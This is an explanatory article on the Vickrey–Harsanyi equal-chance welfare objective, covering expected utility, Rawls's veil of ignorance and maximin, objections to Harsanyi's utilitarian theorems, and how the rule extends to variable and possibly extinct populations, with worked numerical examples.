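# Equal-chance welfare objectives, long futures and the risk of extinction

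## Choosing as if one could be anyone

In welfare economics and moral philosophy, the equal-chance objective ranks one society above another if a rational chooser would prefer it when facing an equal chance of being each of its members. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi arrived at this rule independently in the 1940s and 1950s. The philosopher John Rawls later gave this kind of imagined choice, in which the chooser picks a society without knowing which person in it they will be, its usual name, the original position. The rule is close to utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, because choosing a society with an equal chance of being anyone in it is a gamble whose value is the average of what its members can expect.

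Vickrey and Harsanyi were thinking of a society with a fixed set of members. Economists have since applied the rule to decisions that affect many generations, especially climate policy. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, adapted it to a human population that could go on indefinitely but will die out at an unknown date. Both versions start with a way of measuring how good a life is.

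### Utility and lotteries over lives

Utility here is a number for how good a whole life is for the person who lives it, derived from choices between lotteries. The best life under consideration has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of a life in between, such as a schoolteacher's, is the probability p at which a rational chooser would be indifferent between having that life for certain and a lottery that gives the best life with probability p and the worst life otherwise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the same procedure with bananas, strawberries and coconuts in place of lives.

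The procedure also fixes the utility of a risky prospect, such as an even chance of a life with utility 0.8 or a life with utility 0.4. The chooser is indifferent between the first life and an 80% chance of the best life, and between the second life and a 40% chance of the best life. Replacing each life with its equivalent lottery gives an overall chance of the best life of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the prospect has a utility of 0.6. This is its expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible life by its probability and adding the results.

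The substitution works only for someone whose preferences meet certain conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the first result of this kind in 1944, and a common modern list has four conditions:

- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: a chooser who ranks prospect X no lower than Y, and Y no lower than Z, also ranks X no lower than Z.
- Independence: adding the same chance of some third prospect to both sides of a comparison does not change which side is better.
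- Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixtures of the first and third are better than the second and others are worse.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but ratios of differences are not. If moving from life a to life b adds twice as much utility as moving from c to d on one admissible scale, it does so on all of them.

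Chichilnisky and colleagues include everything of ethical relevance in the description of a life: the date and circumstances of birth, upbringing and death, the person's own preferences and beliefs, and even the harm of living in an unequal society. This turns differences between people into differences between lives, so the same utility function can apply to everyone.

### Before and after the risk resolves

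There are two ways of looking at a policy whose uncertain results affect several people. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ana and Ben have good or poor lives. Under one policy, heads gives both of them a good life and tails gives both a poor one. Under another, heads gives Ana the good life and Ben the poor one, and tails does the reverse.

Ex ante evaluation is based on each person's prospects before the coin lands. Ana and Ben each have an even chance of a good life under either policy, so the two policies are equally good ex ante. Ex post evaluation is based on the final distributions and then on their probabilities. Ana and Ben are certain to end up equal under the first policy and unequal under the second. Someone who minds inequality for its own sake will prefer the first policy, and someone who mainly fears that everybody will lose together will prefer the second.

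Under the plain Pareto principle, a change is an improvement if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The ex ante version applies this test to people's prospects, and usually adds that two policies are equally good if everyone's prospects are equally good under both. It therefore ranks the two coin tosses equally. The equal-chance objective does too, since a chooser who might turn out to be Ana or Ben has an even chance of the good life either way. Not everyone accepts that the two tosses are equally good.

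### Vickrey, Harsanyi and the distribution of income

By the time Vickrey and Harsanyi wrote, many economists had stopped treating social welfare as a sum of utilities. Followers of Vilfredo Pareto had objected that nobody could measure such utilities or compare them between people. Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with a more general "social welfare function" of economic and other social variables, whose form each user chooses by their own ethical or political judgement. Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens with this history. Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018) that Harsanyi departed from the trend of his day by building a social welfare function out of von Neumann and Morgenstern's new theory of choice under risk.

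In *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, Vickrey (1945) proposed to measure how much an extra dollar is worth to people at different incomes by observing which gambles they take. He wanted to apply the results to social policy, particularly to the distribution of income, where gains to the poor must be weighed against losses to the rich. He connected gambles to distribution in a single informal paragraph, where he imagined a person choosing which of several economies to join, with "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member of it". In 1960 he restated the idea as the choice of a would-be immigrant who compares communities without knowing what income each would bring.

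Suppose utility is proportional to the square root of income, so that incomes of 10,000, 40,000 and 90,000 give utilities of 1, 2 and 3 units. In one economy, half the people earn 10,000 and half earn 90,000. In another, everyone earns 40,000. Average income is 50,000 in the first and 40,000 in the second, but average utility is 2 in both, so someone with an equal chance of being anyone in the economy they chose would be indifferent between them. The chooser's aversion to risk determines how much average income they would give up for equality, which in this example is up to a fifth.

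In his first paper on the subject, *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, Harsanyi (1953) argued that the utility economists use in judging welfare is the same as the utility that explains how people take risks. He held that a judgement about income distribution is impersonal if the person making it is in "complete ignorance" of their own place and of the places of those dear to them. He modelled that ignorance as an equal chance of landing in each position. On this account, judging a distribution fairly is a choice under risk, so the same utilities apply to both.

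Harsanyi and Vickrey soon differed over what the chooser does not know. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, traces the difference to a footnote in the 1955 paper, where Harsanyi requires the chooser to take on the other person's tastes and attitudes as well as their income and social position. Vickrey's chooser keeps their own tastes and does not know only what their income will be. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, illustrates the difference with a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fanatic who must attend a match together. A chooser with an equal chance of being either needs to know what an afternoon of baseball is like for the person who loves cricket, and cannot infer this from their own opinion of baseball. Harsanyi's version is therefore better suited to moral judgement, though it requires the chooser to imagine far more.

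### The value of a policy for n people

Suppose the members of a society are numbered from 1 to n, and the list is the same whatever policy the society adopts. A risky policy is a lottery over complete outcomes, each of which assigns a life to every person. This lottery determines the prospect of person i, which is the probability of each life that i might lead. Let Eᵢ be the expected utility of that prospect.

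The chooser in the original position faces one more lottery on top of the policy's own risk, the one that settles who they will be. They become person i with probability 1/n. Their chance of living a particular life as person i is therefore 1/n times the chance that the policy gives i that life. Multiply each such chance by the utility of the life and add up over all the lives that i might lead, and the contribution of person i comes to Eᵢ/n. Adding over everyone gives the equal-chance objective:

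W = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ) / n

The value of a policy is the average of the n people's expected utilities. Averaging over people first and then over the policy's possible outcomes gives the same result as averaging in the reverse order. The formula also satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle, because improving one person's prospects without worsening anyone else's raises the average.

Suppose a village of three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, must decide whether to build a dam. Without the dam (policy A), each is certain to have a life of utility 0.60. The dam (policy B) has a three-in-four chance of working. If it works, Ana and Ben prosper, but the reservoir floods Cleo's farm. If it fails, Ana and Ben lose their savings, while Cleo keeps her farm and the compensation for it.

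| | A: no dam | B: dam works (3/4) | B: dam fails (1/4) | B: expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.750 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.650 |
| Cleo | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.475 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.625 |

Someone with an equal chance of being each villager would build the dam, because their expected welfare is 0.625 with it and 0.60 without it. The Pareto principle could not have settled the question, since Cleo's prospects are worse with the dam. If the dam succeeds with probability q, expected welfare is 0.70q + 0.40(1 − q), which exceeds 0.60 only if q is above two thirds. The comparison does not take into account that Cleo loses if the dam succeeds, or that every possible result of building leaves the village unequal.

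### Why the weights are equal

The chances in the original position do not logically have to be equal. Chichilnisky and colleagues begin with the general case, where the chooser becomes person i with some fixed probability mᵢ, so a policy's value is the weighted sum m₁E₁ + m₂E₂ + … + mₙEₙ. They then add a requirement from the philosopher Patrick Suppes called permutation equity, under which swapping two people's situations makes no moral difference.

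If Cleo has a weight of one half in the village, and Ana and Ben a quarter each, the dam is now worth 0.5875 and ranks below policy A, which is worth 0.60. If Ana and Cleo then trade places in both policies, so that Ana owns the farm in the valley and Cleo has Ana's old prospects, policy A is still worth 0.60, but the dam rises to about 0.656 and ranks first. The ranking has reversed even though nothing has changed except which of the two women owns the farm.

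The same thing can happen whenever two weights differ. Take two policies that affect only persons j and k, and let the first policy be better than the second by dⱼ for j and by dₖ for k, in expected utility. The difference in value between the policies is

mⱼdⱼ + mₖdₖ

and after j and k swap situations it becomes

mⱼdₖ + mₖdⱼ.

Permutation equity requires the two expressions always to have the same sign. Suppose j gains exactly what k loses, so that dⱼ = d and dₖ = −d, with d positive. The first expression is then (mⱼ − mₖ)d and the second is (mₖ − mⱼ)d, which have opposite signs unless mⱼ = mₖ. Conversely, if the two weights are equal, the two expressions are identical, so swapping j and k cannot change a ranking. Since j and k could be any pair, all n weights must be equal. They are probabilities that sum to 1, so each must be 1/n.

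The reason for adding utilities comes from expected utility theory, and permutation equity then selects equal weights from among all the weighted sums. Permutation equity alone does not require adding, since a rule that ranks societies by the life of their worst-off member, as Rawls's approach suggests, also satisfies it. It does give a reason for equal chances, which the founders largely left out. Vickrey gave none, as Mongin observes, and Harsanyi moved from ignorance to equal probability by the old and contested principle that possibilities are equally likely when there is no reason to favour one over another. But justifying equal chances by permutation equity requires a second moral premise. Mongin thinks that assuming equal treatment from the outset "takes the edge off the argument", whose appeal was that so much followed from ignorance alone.

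### Fixed numbers and long futures

With n fixed, policies rank the same by average utility as by total utility, because the total is n times the average. In the village the totals are 1.875 with the dam and 1.80 without it, so the dam ranks higher either way. Vickrey had the total in mind and Harsanyi the average, but the choice did not affect the rankings in the problems they were discussing.

Over a long future, the total and the average can rank policies differently, because the number of people who will ever live depends on the choice. Prosperity, war and housing prices all affect how many children people have. If a fourth villager, with a life of utility 0.40, would be born only without the dam, policy A would have a total of 2.20 and an average of 0.55. Maximizing the total would now mean leaving the river alone, while maximizing the average would still mean building the dam. A chooser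 with an equal chance of being anyone also has to decide whether "anyone" includes the fourth villager if she is never born.

People may also keep being born forever, in which case the formula has no finite n to divide by.

It is also unsafe to assume that later generations will exist. Chichilnisky and colleagues list an ageing sun that will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, along with asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts from within the galaxy, any of which could end human life at a date nobody can predict. A person can be born in the fiftieth century only if humanity lasts that long, so the chooser in the original position cannot count on becoming that person.

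## From equal chances to utilitarianism, premise by premise

Getting from an equal chance of being anyone to utilitarianism takes four premises:

- Veil: one society is better than another exactly when a self-interested chooser would prefer it, given an equal chance of being each of its members.
- Expected utility: the chooser prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility.
- Agreement: all choosers would rank lotteries over whole lives in the same way, including lives that combine one person's circumstances with another person's tastes.
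- Measurement: the utilities that represent this ranking measure how well people's lives go.

The veil premise turns a moral question into a question about one person's prospects, and the expected utility premise makes the answer depend on an average. The agreement premise is needed because each chooser could otherwise have a different average, and the measurement premise makes it an average of welfare. Critics have attacked all four premises.

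### Choosing for oneself behind a veil

Rawls called the chooser's ignorance of who they are the "veil of ignorance", and he used it to argue against utilitarianism. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he objected that utilitarians apply to a whole society a way of deciding that suits a single person, and so fail to take the distinction between persons seriously. A student may reasonably accept three poor years for a better career, because the person who bears the hardship also gets the benefit. In the village, the dam raises Ana's expected utility by 0.15 and Ben's by 0.05, and lowers Cleo's by 0.125. Someone who might turn out to be any of the three can treat Cleo's loss as a risk worth taking. But Cleo has no chance of being Ana or Ben, and their gains do not make up for her loss.

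A follower of Harsanyi can answer that the chooser considers Cleo's life as carefully as the others and gives it the same weight. Rawls would not have denied this, but he doubted that giving lives equal weight in one person's gamble is the right way to treat separate people. For this reason, Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute* that the two men were modelling different moral ideals and that neither won. On his reading, we can use decision theory to work out what follows from each ideal, but not to choose between them.

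Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, also points out that even if a self-interested person behind the veil would maximise average utility, it does not follow that the rest of us have any reason to. Thomas therefore drops the chooser and derives the veil from three principles about which lotteries are better. In this version, one distribution of lives is at least as good as another exactly when an equal chance of each life in the first would be at least as good for an individual as an equal chance of each life in the second.

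Suppose Ana will have life x and Ben will have life y. The argument compares this arrangement with two others, in which a coin toss decides which lives they have.

| | Ana, heads | Ana, tails | Ben, heads | Ben, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coin | x | x | y | y |
| Opposite fates | x | y | y | x |
| Shared fate | x | y | x | y |

With no coin, one person has x and the other has y. With opposite fates, one person also has x and the other y, whichever way the coin lands. The first principle is that two lotteries are equally good if they give the same chances to the same patterns of lives, regardless of who has which life. Opposite fates and no coin are therefore equally good.

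The second principle is that two lotteries are equally good if each person's prospect is the same in both. Like the two coin tosses in the earlier example, opposite fates and shared fate give each person the same prospect, an even chance of x or y. They are therefore also equally good, which makes shared fate exactly as good as no coin.

The third principle applies only to lotteries in which everybody is certain to have the same life as everybody else. One such lottery is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good for each person. We can convert a second society, where Ana will have life a and Ben will have life b, to shared fate in the same way as the first. The first society is then at least as good as the second exactly when an even chance of x or y is at least as good for an individual as an even chance of a or b. This is the veil premise for two people, and the same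 proof works for any finite number.

Each principle has opponents. The economist Peter Diamond thought it fairer to toss a coin for the better life than to give it to Ana outright, which conflicts with the first principle. People who value equality in the final outcome reject the second because they prefer a shared fate to opposite fates. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, reject the third. In a society with only one member, they prefer a certain utility of 1 to an even chance of 2 or 0, even though the two may be equally good for that person.

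Thomas has a similar reply to all of them. Suppose shared fate is better than opposite fates because it leaves Ana and Ben equal. Then it should still be better if x and y are both a tiny bit lower under shared fate. But Ana and Ben would then both have worse prospects than under opposite fates, so the supposedly better arrangement would be worse for everyone. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the point of equality is to benefit people. It is less serious for someone who thinks equality has value of its own. Thomas allows that such a person could accept the three principles as an account of what is good for people and weigh equality separately.

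Together, the first two steps of the derivation replace a society in which one person is certain to do worse with one in which both people take the same gamble. Rawls's complaint applies to the first step. Someone who thinks the worse-off person's lack of any chance at the better life matters morally in itself will reject that step.

### Probabilities and maximin

Rawls thought nothing in the original position justifies believing that one is equally likely to be any person. Many critics of the old principle behind Harsanyi's equal chances would agree, but, as Mongin notes, Rawls went much further and refused to model the chooser's ignorance with probabilities at all. His chooser follows the maximin rule, which selects the society whose worst-off member does best. Besides the missing probabilities, Rawls justified this caution on the grounds that the chooser cares little for gains above the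 minimum that maximin secures and that the other options might turn out to be intolerable. He also compared positions by income, liberties and other all-purpose goods, not by utility.

If maximin is applied to utilities anyway, it can reject large gains for almost everyone to prevent a small loss to one person. Suppose a thousand people all have a utility of 0.60 in one society, while in another 999 of them have 0.95 and one has 0.59. Maximin selects the first society, even though average utility is about 0.95 in the second. Rawls could reply that his conditions for using maximin do not hold here, since the gains are large and nobody's position is intolerable. But the more he relies on that reply, the more the case for maximin depends on facts about the options and the less it depends on ignorance.

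Harsanyi replied in 1975 in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and a much better one in Chicago that requires flying there. The plane might crash, so under maximin this person should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi added that a chooser who follows the rule in the original position behaves as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person in society, and that ignorance gives them no reason to believe this either. Rawls maintained that he meant the rule for society's basic institutions, not for small decisions like whether to take a flight, but Harsanyi could not see why the size of a decision should change the principle for making it.

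The Chicago example does not fully apply to Rawls's chooser, who cannot judge any danger to be unlikely. Thomas grants that expected utility is questionable for someone who has no idea of the probabilities. But if the original position is only a device for reconstructing moral judgements, its designer can stipulate any degree of ignorance and any decision rule, and the only test is whether the resulting judgements are plausible. Thomas thinks that maximin fails this test. The derivation from the three principles also makes stipulation unnecessary, because it leads to equal chances rather than a lottery with unknown probabilities. Rawls would then have to reject one of the three principles, and the dispute would be about the veil of ignorance rather than probability.

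Mongin explores a position between the two men. Under standard Bayesian theory, a rational chooser must have some probabilities but need not treat ignorance as equal chances. If observer i assigns probability pᵢ(j) to being person j, they value a policy by summing, over all persons j, pᵢ(j) times the expected utility they attribute to j. These weights are usually unequal and can differ between observers. Mongin admits that this may be unpalatable, but it is what the argument supports if impartiality means only not knowing who one is.

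### Keeping the veil without expected utility

Maximin breaks the independence condition of expected utility theory. It ranks two prospects as equals if each comes with the same small chance of a terrible life, however different they are otherwise. Other theories break the condition less drastically. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, for example, lets a rational person give extra weight to the worse possibilities.

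*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) shows that the veil can be used without this condition, and without completeness or continuity. It starts with a ranking of prospects by how good they are for an individual. For a fixed population, any such ranking, together with more general versions of the three principles above, determines exactly one ranking of policies for society. One policy ranks above another if it gives a better prospect to someone with an equal chance of being in each person's position.

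This allows some lives to be impossible to compare and some to be infinitely better than others. If the individual ranking satisfies independence, the social ranking follows expected total utility, although a utility may have to be a list of numbers instead of a single number if completeness or continuity fails. If the individual ranking violates independence, the social ranking can look egalitarian. McCarthy and colleagues recommend reserving the word "utilitarian" for rankings that satisfy independence.

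A small example shows a drawback of giving up independence. Suppose a cautious chooser values a prospect at the midpoint between its expected utility and its worst possible utility. Ana can have a safe life with utility 0.5 or take a gamble with equal chances of utility 1 and utility 0.2. The safe life is worth 0.5. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 and a worst result of 0.2, so it is worth 0.4, and the safe life is better for Ana. Ben has a utility of 0 whatever happens to her.

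For someone with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben, the worst result is 0 whether Ana plays safe or gambles. The expected utility is 0.25 if she plays safe and 0.30 if she gambles, so the two options are worth 0.125 and 0.15. The gamble now ranks first, although it is worse for Ana and makes no difference to Ben.

This violates the ex ante Pareto principle, and the violation does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, given their other axioms, independence for individuals is essentially equivalent to a strong Pareto condition for society. So anyone who accepts the three principles and rejects any policy that is worse for someone and better for nobody has a reason to accept independence, even if they do not think rationality requires it.

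### Whether everyone would rank lives alike

To deal with differences in taste, Vickrey made what he called the "heroic assumption" in 1960 that people have exactly similar preferences, apart from differences due to age, sex or family status. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik objected in 1968 that people have different attitudes to risk and that there seems to be no reason why they should not.

Pattanaik also found a problem with the scales on which the chooser measures different people's utilities. In the earlier example, a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fanatic must attend a match together. Each fan's choices between lotteries determine a utility for each outing, but only on that fan's own scale.

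| | Cricket fan | Baseball fan | Total | Baseball fan, scale tripled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cricket match | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Baseball game | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Tripling the baseball fan's utilities changes none of the fan's choices, but it moves the baseball game into first place. More generally, the chooser could multiply each person's utilities by a different positive number. Hammond observes that if everyone else's multipliers are close enough to zero, one person becomes a dictator over any given finite set of outcomes.

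Hammond proposes to settle the scales by having the chooser also rank lotteries that give unequal chances of being different people, as if the chooser could decide how likely they were to become each one. He calls this the extended original position. Suppose the chooser is indifferent between being the baseball fan at a baseball game and taking a lottery that gives an 80% chance of being the cricket fan at a cricket match and a 20% chance of being the cricket fan at a baseball game. On the cricket fan's scale, the baseball game is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 to the baseball fan. If a similar comparison gives 0.6 for the baseball fan at a cricket match, choosing baseball over cricket would make the baseball fan better off by 0.3 and the cricket fan worse off by 0.5, so they should go to the cricket.

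This solves the scaling problem for one chooser. Another chooser might answer the questions about lotteries differently and send the pair to the baseball. Hammond does not claim to show that all choosers would agree.

Mongin works out what happens if they do not. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility that observer i assigns to an outcome for person j. Observer i then judges the outcome by

wᵢ = (uᵢ₁ + uᵢ₂ + … + uᵢₙ) / n

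and there is a separate formula of this kind for every observer. It does not help to require observers to respect each person's preferences about their own life. Two observers can both accept that a banker would like more money and still disagree about whether a rich banker or a poor shoemaker has the preferable life.

Harsanyi thought that psychology would remove such disagreements. People's preferences have causes, and someone who knew all the causes and the laws that govern them could predict how satisfied any person would be in any circumstances. The laws are the same for everyone, so he concluded that all observers must share a single utility function. Mongin answers that predicting how satisfied someone would be is different from preferring to be that person. In his altered version of a La Fontaine fable, a rich, worried banker and a poor, lighthearted shoemaker can both understand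 the two lives perfectly and still each prefer the other's.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had tried a related way to reach agreement. Following Jan Tinbergen, he suggested including whatever makes people's preferences differ in the description of the options. A chooser would then compare, for instance, having the banker's wealth and upbringing with having the shoemaker's poverty and upbringing. Once the options include every cause of disagreement, he argued, all choosers should have the same "fundamental preferences". The philosopher John Broome replied in 1993 that a cause of preference is not an object of preference. If the banker's upbringing made him value leisure, it still affects how he ranks the two options even when their descriptions include upbringings.

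Hammond thinks part of Kolm's idea may be defensible. He sketches a set of "ethical types", where a person's type both determines how they rank lives and is part of the lives they rank, so the same thing can be a cause and an object of preference. But he finds no formal justification for Kolm's stronger claim that everyone would have the same ranking.

Broome's objection also matters for Chichilnisky and colleagues, whose single utility function for everybody relies on the same step. If that function is meant to represent what all people would in fact prefer, it has the same weakness as Kolm's. It avoids this weakness if it represents which lives are better for the people who live them, because the banker and the shoemaker could agree about which of them is better off even though they disagree about whom they would rather be.

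Mongin considers well-being the more promising basis for agreement, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences, so the argument then needs another reason to think that the value of a risky prospect is its expected well-being. Thomas also uses well-being, and assumes from the start that some prospects are better for an individual than others. If two reasonable people differ over a gamble only because one is more cautious, perhaps neither option is better for an individual and each person is free to choose. On this view, the agreement premise no longer conflicts with the variety of actual tastes, but some policies may be impossible to rank.

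### Whether utilities measure welfare

Suppose everyone does agree about lotteries over lives, and let u be the resulting utilities. Two societies, North and South, each have two members. The right-hand side of the table shows the square root of each utility.

| | u, first person | u, second person | Sum | √u, first person | √u, second person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
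| South | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The chooser prefers North, which has the higher sum of u. But both scales put the four lives in the same order, and we cannot tell from the chooser's preferences which scale measures welfare. If welfare is √u, North has the lower total welfare, and the chooser is maximising the sum of squared welfare, which favours inequality. If welfare is u², the chooser is maximising the sum of the square roots of welfare, which favours the worse off. More generally, if welfare is g(u) for some increasing function g, the equal-chance objective is to maximise the average of g⁻¹(welfare), where g⁻¹ converts welfare back into u. This is a utilitarian rule only if the graph of g is a straight line.

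Amartya Sen raised this objection and John Weymark developed it. They concluded that Harsanyi had used the mathematics of expected utility to represent a ranking as a sum but had not shown that the numbers in the sum measured welfare.

Mongin notes that the objection works only if all we know about people's preferences is how they rank things, so one reply is to bring in more information. If people can also say how much more they prefer one life to another, and these judgements match the differences in u, there is a reason to use u and not √u. But they need not match. Somebody could think that raising u from 0.09 to 0.36 improves a life exactly as much as raising it from 0.36 to 0.81, and still prefer an even chance of 0.09 or 0.81 to a certain 0.36. This person likes risk, but has not obviously misjudged how good the lives are.

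Broome suggested another reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991), that we may have no notion of the amount of good in a life apart from how that good weighs against other goods, including when there is risk. On this view, no scale could measure welfare better than one that comes from lotteries. Chichilnisky and colleagues take a similar approach when they define utility by choices between lotteries. The premise then becomes much harder to deny, but part of the conclusion that society should maximise average welfare becomes a matter of definition.

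McCarthy and colleagues take no side. They point out that Harsanyi's rule has the formal features that people now associate with utilitarianism, whatever its utilities measure. For instance, it satisfies the Pareto principle and is indifferent to how equally utility is distributed. They also infer from the objection that if classical utilitarians have an independent measure of welfare, they seem to have no commitment to expected utility theory, so a theorem that does without it should suit them better.

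The objection is about whether to call the ranking of policies utilitarian, and it does not change the ranking itself. Anyone who accepts the other three premises must still rank North above South.

### Harsanyi's theorem without a veil

Harsanyi's 1955 paper contains a second argument, the aggregation theorem, in which nobody imagines being anyone else. It has three premises. Each person's ranking of risky policies satisfies expected utility theory, society's ranking does too, and society respects the ex ante Pareto principle. The conclusion is that the value of a policy to society is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities,

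W = a₁E₁ + a₂E₂ + … + aₙEₙ + b

where b is a constant and all the weights can be positive.

The proof starts from the Pareto principle, which implies that two policies are equally good if they give everyone the same expected utilities, so W can depend only on the list E₁, …, Eₙ. If a fair coin decides between two policies, each Eᵢ is halfway between its values for the two policies, and so is W, because individuals and society all use expected utility. With other odds, each Eᵢ and W are averages weighted by those odds. W therefore changes in a straight line as the list moves from one policy's values to another's, which means it must be a weighted sum of the Eᵢ plus a constant.

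The theorem does not require the weights to be equal. In the village, a rule that gives Cleo half the total weight rejects the dam and a rule with equal weights accepts it, yet both satisfy all three premises. The weights also have no meaning apart from the scale of each person's utilities, because doubling Ana's utilities and halving her weight leaves W unchanged. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi added a form of permutation equity. As Thomas explains, this makes sense only if one can say when Ana's life would be as good for her as Ben's life is for him, a comparison between people that the theorem itself does not need.

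The Sen-Weymark objection applies here too, since replacing u with √u would also turn this sum into something else. But the agreement premise is no longer needed. Pattanaik saw this as a way to save the original position when choosers disagree, by treating each observer's moral ranking as an individual preference and using the theorem to combine the rankings. Mongin doubts that the Pareto principle should apply so directly to moral opinions. Another obstacle is that the theorem fails when people assign different probabilities to events, even with weak forms of the Pareto principle.

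Later work has weakened the theorem's assumptions. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, keep independence but drop continuity and completeness. Their result therefore allows for someone who finds fame and love only roughly comparable and cares about money only to break ties. Their Pareto conditions add that if one person cannot compare two options and everyone else finds the first at least as good, society may not rank the first as at least as good. With a finite population, a sum still determines society's ranking. With an infinite population, they prove only that society's ranking depends linearly on the individual rankings, which does not guarantee that it can be calculated by adding across people.

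The three principles that Thomas uses to derive the veil, combined with expected utility theory for individuals, lead to the unweighted sum without Harsanyi's assumption that society's ranking also satisfies expected utility theory. They do presuppose comparisons between different people's lives, but Thomas thinks that anyone who hopes to weigh one person's loss against another's gain needs those comparisons anyway.

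## People who might never exist

Giving someone an equal chance of being anyone requires specifying who "anyone" includes. In a society with fixed membership, it includes all the members. But when a policy affects who is born, the members depend on which option is chosen, and there are at least three possibilities for who is in the original position: a single generation that does not know which generation it is, everyone who will actually live, or a fixed pool of possible people, some of whom will never be born.

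### A generation that does not know which it is

Rawls's choosers all belong to the same generation, but they do not know which one. He used this arrangement to work out how much each generation should save for later ones. If the choosers were purely self-interested, they would save nothing, because their decision cannot change what earlier generations saved. To avoid this result, Rawls assumed in *A Theory of Justice* that the choosers care about their descendants, as parents do. He later replaced this assumption with a requirement that they pick the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

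Either way, they arrive at what Rawls called the just savings principle. Each generation must do its fair share to build up just institutions and the wealth that sustains them, and the duty to accumulate more ends once these are secure. Rawls accepted that maximin, which protects the worst-off, would forbid the earliest generation to save at all, since that generation is likely to be the poorest and later ones cannot pay it back. He therefore did not apply maximin between generations.

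The just savings principle covers what each generation should leave behind, but not how many people there should be to inherit it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka objected in 1975 that Rawls's original position favours people who already exist over people who might never exist. Thomas finds two objections in this. The first is that only one generation takes part, which Rawls could fix by including all the others. The second is that every chooser is certain to exist, so nobody behind the veil has a reason to care about people who would exist under one policy but not another.

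### Everyone who will live

Suppose instead that the chooser has an equal chance of being each person who will ever live. A policy is then worth the average utility of the people who live under it, as in a fixed society, but policies can now differ in how many people that is. The chooser maximises the average and is indifferent to the number of people. Harsanyi defended this result in letters to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Rawls, though not a utilitarian, agreed that the choosers in his own theory would prefer average utility to total utility.

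In an example from Thomas, a world containing one person with a utility of 100 is then better than a world containing a hundred people with 99 each. A person certain to exist loses one unit of utility in the larger world, and the other ninety-nine good lives make no difference to that person.

The average gives stranger results when lives are so bad that not living them would be better. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hell in which ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years, and another in which ten million suffer it for one day less. Average utility is slightly higher in the second hell, and a self-interested person who had to be in one of the two would choose it. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the second hell is better. Parfit thought the mistake was to assume that the chooser will exist whatever happens. He compared this to choosing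 a principle that would disadvantage women while assuming that one will certainly be a man.

### A pool of possible people

Kavka's remedy was to give the chooser an equal chance of being anyone who would exist under either of the two policies being compared. Someone who would exist under only one policy then counts in the evaluation of both.

Let the pool contain N people, of whom n live under a given policy with utilities u₁, …, uₙ, and let ω be the value of non-existence, the utility that the chooser assigns to never being born. The chooser has a chance of 1/N of being each person who lives and a chance of (N − n)/N of never existing, so the policy is worth

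W = [u₁ + … + uₙ + (N − n)ω] / N

which is the same as

W = ω + [(u₁ − ω) + … + (uₙ − ω)] / N.

Since ω and N are the same for both policies, the ranking depends only on the sum in square brackets. If ω is 0, this is the sum of utilities, and the chooser is a total utilitarian. If ω is some other number c, it is the sum after subtracting c from each person's utility, and the chooser is a critical-level utilitarian. The pool's size does not affect the ranking, as long as the pool is finite and contains everyone who could exist under either policy. Chichilnisky and colleagues also start with a pool, a maximal population of possible people.

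Suppose the pool contains ten people. Under option A, four of them live, each with a utility of 10. Under option B, all ten live, each with a utility of 5.

| | A: 4 people at 10 | B: 10 people at 5 | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 10 | 5 | A |
| Total utility | 40 | 50 | B |
| Total above a critical level of 2 | 32 | 30 | A |

Someone who might be any of the ten has a 40% chance of living under option A. If non-existence is worth 0, A is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 and B is worth 5. If non-existence is worth 2, A is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, while B is still worth 5 because all ten people exist under B. A is better than B whenever non-existence is worth more than 5/3.

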